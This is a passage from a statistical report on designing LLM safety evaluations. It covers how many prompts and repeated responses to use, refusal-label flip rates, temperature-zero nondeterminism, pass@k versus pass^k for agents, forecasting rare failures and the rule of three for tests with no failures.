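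### When to add responses and when to add prompts

If new prompts were free, a tester should always prefer them, since 10,000 prompts with one response each do at least as well as any other way of collecting 10,000 responses. But someone has to write a good harmful prompt and check that it belongs in the test, while another response costs only computing time and grading. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per prompt is approximately:

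k ≈ √((cost of a new prompt / cost of a response) × (V_within / V_between))

If a new prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the best number of responses per prompt is one for model A and about nine for model C. For model B, adding prompts helps only by adding responses.

An engineering post by the job-search company Indeed recommends starting with three or five runs per input, partly because estimating ρ requires repeated runs. Indeed found that ρ varied widely between small models when it compared their accuracy on maths questions, at temperature zero, with and without an instruction to think step by step. For Gemma 3 12B, ρ for this difference in accuracy was 0.89, and using five runs instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by only about 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, ρ was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval by more than half.

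Wang found across many benchmarks that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise. This seems to favour repeats, but the finding concerns differences between two models that answer the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the between-question variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A threshold test compares one model with a fixed number, so none of that variation cancels out.

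In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error of the difference between two models from about 4 points to between 1 and 2 when the models are compared problem by problem. Without matching by problem, averaging reduces it only from about 6 points to 4. A threshold test resembles the unmatched comparison, so averaging helps it less than Wang's main finding suggests.

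### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether V_between belongs in the calculation depends on what the tester wants to know. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, for a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, for all similar questions. For a fixed set, the choice of prompts is not a source of error, so the variance is only V_within/(n × k). For the wider population, the variance includes both terms.

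If model A fails on five of the tester's 1,000 prompts, its failure rate on that benchmark is exactly 0.5%. But the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for all similar prompts, the generalized rate, is 1.05%, so the test does not establish that the model meets the 1% requirement. A limit on responses to harmful requests in general must be checked against the generalized rate. Benchmark accuracy would be enough only if the requirement named the prompts, as with a regulator's fixed list of requests that a model must refuse. Wang compares such cases to a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers.

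The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy also affects which error bars are valid. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, discusses the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Wang criticises evaluators who make the opposite mistake by running the same questions several times and reporting the spread between runs as the only measure of noise. This method leaves out the data noise and would give model A an error of zero.

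NIST found a milder version of the contrast between models A and B in real results. The tested models scored about 83% on average on two groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical statements are valid. Their answers to each question were more consistent in the table group, but the questions in that group differed more from one another. Asking each question repeatedly would therefore reduce the error more for the logic questions.

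### How often safety verdicts change

The copyright request that Larsen describes comes from a larger experiment on how a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

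According to the October 2026 version of the paper, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 responses, depending on the model. These figures combine the effects of seed and temperature. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts across the four models received more than one label at temperature zero, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0.

These flip rates are not failure rates. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance, and if partial compliance counts as safe, the average flip rate over all settings falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flip rates also rise with the number of responses per prompt. Over 20 responses, model B would flip on about 18% of prompts and model A on none, although both have a failure rate of 1%. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, possibly because the models' answers were less coherent.

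Larsen also estimates how often a single response gives the wrong verdict on a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one response matched the most common label among all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, so a single-response test misjudged about 7.5% of prompts. Larsen reports this figure for only one of the four models, and the figure pools the four temperatures. When a response was compared with the most common label among five responses at the same temperature, the error was 1.3% at temperature zero and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. The true error is probably somewhat higher, because the single response is counted in determining the most common label.

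Misjudging a prompt matters to a tester who wants to know which prompts are dangerous, but it matters much less for an average failure rate, because the errors go in both directions. An occasional unsafe response to a mostly safe prompt raises the measured rate, and an occasional refusal of a mostly unsafe prompt lowers it. With one response per prompt, the measured rate is correct on average.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and the paper's analysis combines them by taking the most common label. This would distort a test of the 1% requirement, because a majority vote over three responses would make model B's failure rate appear to be 0.03%, while model A's would stay at 1%. Indeed found the same problem in a simulation. When a model was right 70% of the time, its majority vote was right more often, and practically none of the intervals calculated from majority votes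 over five runs contained the true 70%. A tester who wants the average rate should average the repeated responses.

Larsen's numbers may not apply to the most capable models, because all four tested models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The requests were direct and did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. No humans checked the labels, and some of the variation came from the grader. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 of the prompts, but for nine of those prompts the grader gave different labels to the identical responses.

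### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text for all five seeds on only 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 17.6%, even though the seed should have no effect at that setting.

Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation between runs to server load. It rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because a chip performs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the reason, which is that when a model processes text, there is usually no step in which the finishing order affects a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch of requests, even though the batch changes from run to run.

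*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of rounding. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on the order in which they are added. In one of the paper's examples, "know" was the most likely next word in one run, at 49.75%, and "have" was second. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

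Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points on a set of competition maths problems and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has more questions. Calculating with 32-bit numbers reduced these figures to zero and 0.12 points.

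Changing the batch doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with one prompt in five batch arrangements. Only one arrangement, a batch of eight, changed the output, starting at the 58th token. The paper presents this as proof that such a change can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Larsen's flip rates at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% depending on the model, are more relevant to safety verdicts, but they include the grader's inconsistency.

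At temperature zero, most prompts in a threshold test fail either almost always or almost never, as they do for model A. Extra responses to each prompt then add little information, so the number of prompts largely determines the margin. Repeated runs on one server also can't reveal any differences between that server and the ones customers use.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random sources of variation, such as prompts and repeats, from fixed choices, such as the temperature and the scoring method. Collecting more data under the same settings reduces only the random variation. To learn the effect of a fixed choice, the tester has to vary it and report how the result changes.

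*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared small Qwen3 models with the thinking mode, in which the model reasons before answering, switched on and off. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 31.7% of final answers were unsafe with thinking off and 40.8% with thinking on. No number of extra responses with thinking off would have revealed the increase.

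### Related prompts

The variance formula assumes that the tester draws each prompt independently. Test sets often violate this because they contain several versions of one request or many requests on one topic. A model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others, so related prompts reduce the effective number of trials, just as repeated responses do.

Suppose a test uses 100 harmful requests, each worded ten ways, and collects one response to each of the 1,000 prompts. If the correlation between wordings of the same request is 0.5, the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 182 independent trials. A zero-failure test needs 299 for the 1% requirement, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model meets it. If wording made no difference and repeated responses never varied, the test would be equivalent to only 100 trials.

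With n requests, m wordings of each and k responses per wording, the variance has three parts:

Var(measured rate) = V_request/n + V_wording/(n × m) + V_response/(n × m × k)

The number of distinct requests divides all three parts of the variance, so adding new requests helps most. To estimate the parts separately, the tester needs several wordings of each request and several runs of each wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to rewording, uses several wordings per question but only one run of each. It therefore can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs, and it treats its estimate for wording as an upper limit.

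Removing near-duplicate prompts solves only part of the problem, because prompts on the same topic can still behave alike. After Larsen removed prompts with very similar text, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen assigned these topics afterwards by searching for keywords, so the groups are rough.

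Topics differ from wordings because the tester usually chooses them deliberately instead of drawing them at random. The main question is then how much weight each topic should get. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most are about reasoning. The framework's overall estimate is roughly 65%, midway between the two topics.

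Luettgau and colleagues consider the midpoint the more intuitive summary. For a requirement that at most 1% of responses be unsafe, the weights should match each topic's share of the harmful requests the model will receive, if that share can be estimated, so neither weighting is automatically right.

### Bootstrap, mixed models and Bayesian models

If the tester draws prompts independently and collects one response from each, the exact binomial calculation is enough. If the tester collects several responses per prompt or uses related prompts, the calculation needs to account for the grouping.

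The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test's own results. In the cluster bootstrap, which Indeed recommends, the tester draws n prompts at random, with replacement, from the n in the test, and includes all of a prompt's responses each time it is drawn. The tester calculates the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times and reads the confidence bound from the spread of the results. If the test contains groups of related prompts, the tester should draw whole groups.

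In Indeed's simulation with 200 prompts and five runs per prompt, 95.2% of the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. Also resampling the responses within each prompt made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary, because it counted the within-prompt variation twice.

However, the simulated model was right only 70% of the time, and the bootstrap works less well when failures are rare. If a test has no failures, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero. If six of 1,000 prompts fail, with one response per prompt, the bootstrap's 95% upper bound is about 1.0% and the model passes, whereas the exact rule allows only four failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass the bootstrap rule about 13% of the time, instead of 2.9% under the exact rule. For the 1% requirement, the cluster bootstrap is therefore reasonable only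 if the test is large enough to include dozens of failing prompts.

A generalized linear mixed model, which AI 800-3 adds to the usual tools, makes stronger assumptions. It describes the log-odds of an unsafe response, log(p/(1 − p)), as an overall level plus an offset for each prompt, and typically assumes that the offsets follow a normal distribution. It uses the data to estimate the overall level and the spread of the offsets.

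NIST tested this method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that it can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages. The gain depends on the assumptions being approximately right. Model A would violate them badly, because its prompts fall into two extreme groups rather than a bell curve. Testers can partly check the assumptions, but they can't learn much about the shape of a distribution from a handful of failures.

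Hierarchical Bayesian models such as HiBayES have a similar structure, with levels for responses, prompts and topics. They also use a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. They estimate the topics jointly, so a topic with few results gets an estimate closer to the overall level. According to Luettgau and colleagues, this keeps the estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. This could be a major advantage in tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

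A Bayesian model also gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, which a confidence bound does not. Luettgau and colleagues argue that decisions near a threshold need probabilistic judgement. For example, if the warning level on a dangerous-capability test is a score above 25%, few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky.

The prior matters most when failures are rare. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues use a standard normal prior for the overall level on the log-odds scale. It is centred on 50%, which is sensible for accuracy on ordinary questions, but a failure rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations away. With four unsafe responses in 1,000 trials, this prior would raise the most probable failure rate from 0.4% to about 0.9%.

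That error would make the test stricter. A prior centred on very low failure rates would make it more lenient and could let a model pass on little evidence. A developer who chose the prior after seeing the results could influence the verdict, so the tester should fix the prior and the acceptance rule in advance.

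## From the failure rate per response to failures in repeated use

All the methods described so far, from the exact binomial calculation to the Bayesian models, estimate the failure rate per response. In use, however, a model answers many requests, and some people repeat or reword a request after a refusal. If a single unsafe answer is enough to cause the harm, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one unsafe answer in a series of attempts.

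### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each attempt fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts are all safe is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

P(at least one failure in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a failure rate of 1%, this is 9.6% for ten attempts, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100.

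When someone repeats the same prompt, p is the failure rate of that prompt, which can differ greatly from the model's average. The share of prompts that produce at least one failure in k attempts is the average of the formula over all prompts:

share of prompts with a failure = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The table applies this to the three models from the previous section. Model A always fails on 1% of prompts, model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and model C fails 20% of the time on 5% of prompts.

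| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | >99.9% | 5% |

After 100 attempts per prompt, 1% of A's prompts and about 63% of B's have produced at least one unsafe response, although both models score 99% per response. For a given average failure rate, this share of prompts is highest when all prompts have the same rate, because repeated failures on the same prompt count only once.

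The three models' chances of at least one failure differ only when a prompt is repeated. If 100 people each send a different prompt, drawn at random, the chance is 63% for all three. The average failure rate is therefore enough to predict failures across many unrelated requests, but not to predict whether a user who keeps repeating a prompt will eventually get a particular answer.

### Success once and success every time

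Developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, summarise repeated runs in two opposite ways. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, contrasts them. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The benchmark's own measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k runs succeed. If every run succeeds with probability s, independently of the others:

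pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

For a dangerous capability, the right measure is usually pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because an attacker may need only one. A model that writes working attack code 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. For a required safe behaviour, the right measure is pass^k, the chance that all k responses are safe. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − pass^k.

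Choosing the wrong measure makes a model look much safer than it is. A model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time has a pass@10 of nearly 100%, since it almost always refuses at least once in ten tries, but a pass^10 (the chance that it refuses all ten times) of 35%.

A high pass@k is less alarming if attackers can't recognise a success or if failed attempts have serious consequences for them. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can identify a working solution. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents on industrial equipment maintenance, uses pass^k because repeated attempts are impractical in that setting.

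To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task r times, counts the successes c, and averages these expressions over the tasks:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(r, k)

The second expression is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. The copyright request that drew three full answers in Larsen's 20 runs had 17 successes, if partial answers count as safe. The estimated pass^5 is 40%, so five attempts would include at least one full answer 60% of the time. Raising the measured success rate of 85% to the fifth power gives 44%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. Neither expression works for k greater than r.

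The runs also must not affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the estimates are valid only if earlier attempts leave everything outside the agent unchanged. For example, if an agent cancels a booking in the first run, the tester has to restore it before the second. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k often deviates from sᵏ because real runs are not independent.

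When success rates differ between tasks, the average pass^k is also higher than the average success rate alone would imply. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task was 25%. (The paper calls the second figure pass@8, but it is pass^8.) If every task had a success rate of 61%, the second figure would be about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

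*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran more recent models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), more than any other model, but its estimated rate of success in all 20 runs (pass^20) was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success in a single run, at 58.3%, but second for pass^20, at 46.9%. Kimi-K3 would be the most worrying model on pass@20 if the tasks had been dangerous, and much less dependable than Claude Opus 5 if they had been required safe behaviours. The true pass^20 values are probably somewhat lower, because the paper estimates them by raising each task's measured success rate to the 20th power.

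When pass@k and pass^k are equal, a model either always succeeds or always fails on each task, as model A does on each prompt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, found this pattern for GPT-6 Astra on one group of tasks with three attempts each. On another group, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

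Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested safety by sending each prompt to a model many times at several temperature settings. Accelerated prompt stress testing is named after a practice in electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat, voltage or vibration to bring out faults sooner.

Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. A shallow test collected three responses per prompt at temperature zero and scored each response 1, 0.5 or 0. A deep test collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and Broadwater checked 100 of its labels by hand.

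In the shallow test, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978. In the deep test at temperature zero, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's were failures, so Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times GPT-OSS's. These rates use a broad definition of failure that includes incoherent text (6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses) and answers that don't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if they give no harmful instructions (14.1% of Gemma's). If only harmful answers count, the rates are 1.3% and 5.4%, and Gemma's is 4.3 times GPT-OSS's. If missing refusals also count but incoherent text doesn't, Gemma's rate is 11 times GPT-OSS's.

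Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences between models. However, the number of responses alone can't explain the contrast between the two tests, because more responses to the same prompts don't tend to raise or lower the average score. On the paper's own scoring scale, the deep test's labels average about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, compared with 0.989 and 0.978 on the shallow test. Chance is very unlikely to explain these gaps, so the two tests probably also graded responses differently.

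The companion paper *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) supports this reading. It reports both benchmark scores and plain failure counts for a test with three responses per prompt. By the failure counts, one model failed about 31.9% of the time and the other three failed between 7% and 11%, so three responses were enough to reveal a large difference.

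Repetition helps show how failures are distributed. In the companion paper's three-response test, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures. If every combination had failed at the average rate of 14.4%, only about 63% would have had none. Failures were therefore concentrated on a minority of prompts, though some of these prompts failed only occasionally. Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts settled only after about 20 to 50 responses.

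A higher temperature didn't always make the models less safe. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates stayed roughly level. A tester therefore can't assume that the highest temperature gives the worst case.

The deep test also has too few prompts to check the 1% requirement. Its 9,000 responses per model at temperature zero came from 90 prompts. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, those responses provide little more information than 90 independent trials would.

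### The Princeton evidence on agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured how consistently AI agents behave. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

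Their measure of consistency for one task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All the models were only modestly consistent, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

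Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score that combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

A separate measure of reliability matters for safety limits even when a model is very capable, because small failure rates add up over repeated use. Even if model B's failure rate fell to 0.1%, 9.5% of its prompts would produce at least one failure within 100 attempts. A perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent and wouldn't need the separate measure, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

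The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why average accuracy is not enough. A developer can identify the tasks an agent fails on and take targeted measures if they are always the same, but not if they differ in each run. This favours model A over model B, but only if the developer's test includes the prompts on which A fails.

The consistency score barely differs between the two models (1 for model A and 0.96 for model B) because both rarely fail. For a 1% safety requirement, the share of prompts with at least one failure in k attempts is a much more sensitive measure.

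Safety can improve even when reliability improves slowly. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one software setup each, and used a language model to judge violations. They also ran the agents at temperature zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they are in use.

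The consequences of a failure also depend on whether anyone checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable if it acts alone.

For agents, failures can also accumulate within a single task. If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 4.9% of tasks will include at least one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not only its final result. For example, an airline agent might change the right booking without checking the customer's identity, and a test of the final result would count this as a success.

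### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A test with 1,000 prompts may include none of the prompts that cause the worst failures among millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how bad those prompts will be. It uses the failure rate of each tested prompt, which can reveal danger even if the test produces no unsafe response. A prompt with a failure rate of 0.1% will usually look safe in a single trial, but it is 1,000 times as likely to fail as a prompt with a rate of 0.0001%.

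The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure rate p of each test prompt, either from many responses or from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a harmful answer.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as the rate rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
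4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of requests in deployment, and convert the score back to a failure rate.

The result is a forecast of the highest failure rate among n requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the upper tail of the scores approaches a straight line.

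Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 then multiplies the exponent by three quarters, from −4 to −3. If this pattern continues, the exponent is −2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about −1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst prompt in a deployment with 100,000 requests therefore has a forecast failure rate of about 2%, 20 times the highest rate in the test.

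The failure rates also give the chance that at least one of n requests produces a failure when the model answers each request once:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues draw the rates at random from the test results and, for the rarest prompts, from the fitted line.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers made forecasts from small subsets of them. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

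Forecasts of the worst prompt's rate were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

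In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. These forecasts were much closer, typically off by a factor of about 1.5. However, the rates were higher and covered a narrower range, which limited how far off the forecasts could be.

The method assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to deployments about 1,000 times as large as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. Because the line depends on ten prompts, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

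The extrapolation also works only if failure rates rise gradually towards the worst prompts. In a test with 100 prompts, model A has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case every measured rate is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate from. A reassuring forecast therefore doesn't rule out a small group of prompts that always fail.

### From tolerated failures to a target level

A developer can also start from the number of failures tolerable in deployment. If the model will receive N harmful requests and has a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures is N × p. Broadwater uses this formula assuming that responses are independent. The formula holds without that assumption, but correlated failures make the actual number less predictable.

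If the model receives one million harmful requests a month, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 unsafe responses. A developer who tolerates an average of 100 a month needs to set the required threshold at 100/1,000,000, or 0.01%.

For a 95% chance that the number of unsafe responses in a month stays at or below 100, the rate has to be slightly lower, at 0.0085%. The formula is the same as for the target level in a test, with the month's requests as the trials and 100 as the number of unsafe responses allowed. For a 95% chance of no unsafe responses in a month, the rate has to be about one in 20 million.

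N should include only requests similar to those in the test. Broadwater calculates about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma, but this rate applies to queries as risky as the test prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

These rates are limits on the true failure rate, so the developer still needs a margin below them to pass a test reliably. With a threshold of 0.01%, 100,000 independent trials and a 5% risk of a false pass, the test can allow at most four unsafe responses. To pass 95% of the time, the model needs a true failure rate of about 0.002%. A developer who wants to show reliably that the model will average no more than 100 failures a month has to aim for an average of about 20.

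The calculation is different if the limit applies to repeated attempts at the same prompt. If at most a share q of prompts may produce a failure within k attempts, a sufficient failure rate per response is:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

To ensure that at most 1% of prompts produce a failure within 100 attempts, an average failure rate of about 0.01% per response is enough, which is a hundred times stricter than 1% per response. This limit still works when failure rates differ between prompts, because for a given average, equal rates cause the most prompts to fail at least once. But it may be much stricter than necessary, since model A meets the same 1% limit on prompts with an average failure rate of 1% per response.

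Users who reword a request after each refusal can succeed more often than this formula predicts, because they learn from the model's answers and may find prompts with higher failure rates. A developer who expects such users has to measure the failure rate under similar conditions before applying the formula.

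## What a test with no failures shows about rare harms

The rarer a harm is, the more likely a test is to end with no failures. The measured failure rate is then 0%, but the true rate can be well above zero. The number of trials determines how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

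(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a test with no failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For 1,000 trials, that is about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

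By the exact formula, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure for a bound of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. In each case, the target level is nearly 60 times lower than the bound.

The rule of three is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, and drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups of patients, where the bound is much weaker. The bound is weaker for subgroups of prompts too. If a model gives no unsafe response to 1,000 prompts, 100 on each of ten topics, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses is 0.3% overall but about 3% for each topic.

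*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied. If a grader misses half of all unsafe responses, 300 responses labelled safe support an upper limit of 2% on the rate of unsafe responses, not 1%.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent causes such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's rate, although the data contain no evidence that the new agent is worse. With a prior based on experience with the old agent, the estimated risk is 0.022%.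 But even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different estimates when a test has no failures.

A cautious bound can make a danger look smaller. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced no false alarms in about 13,000 babies. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate. The bound suits an acceptance rule, where overestimating the failure rate is the safer error, but calculations for other purposes may need the best estimate.

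### How much a clean result changes the odds

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 paper, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour in order to find weaknesses. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, an elevated rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, which in the paper's examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its chance at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

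Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the model has the elevated rate are Λ times what they were before. Kaur expresses the change in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

AdvBench, one of the collections that Larsen used, has 520 prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate passes all of them 0.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate does so 7.4% of the time. A clean result therefore reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which is 3.8 bits of evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the models pass every prompt 59% and 77% of the time, so a clean result provides only 0.38 bits. A tester who considered these two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean result.

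Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce Λ to a chosen value τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

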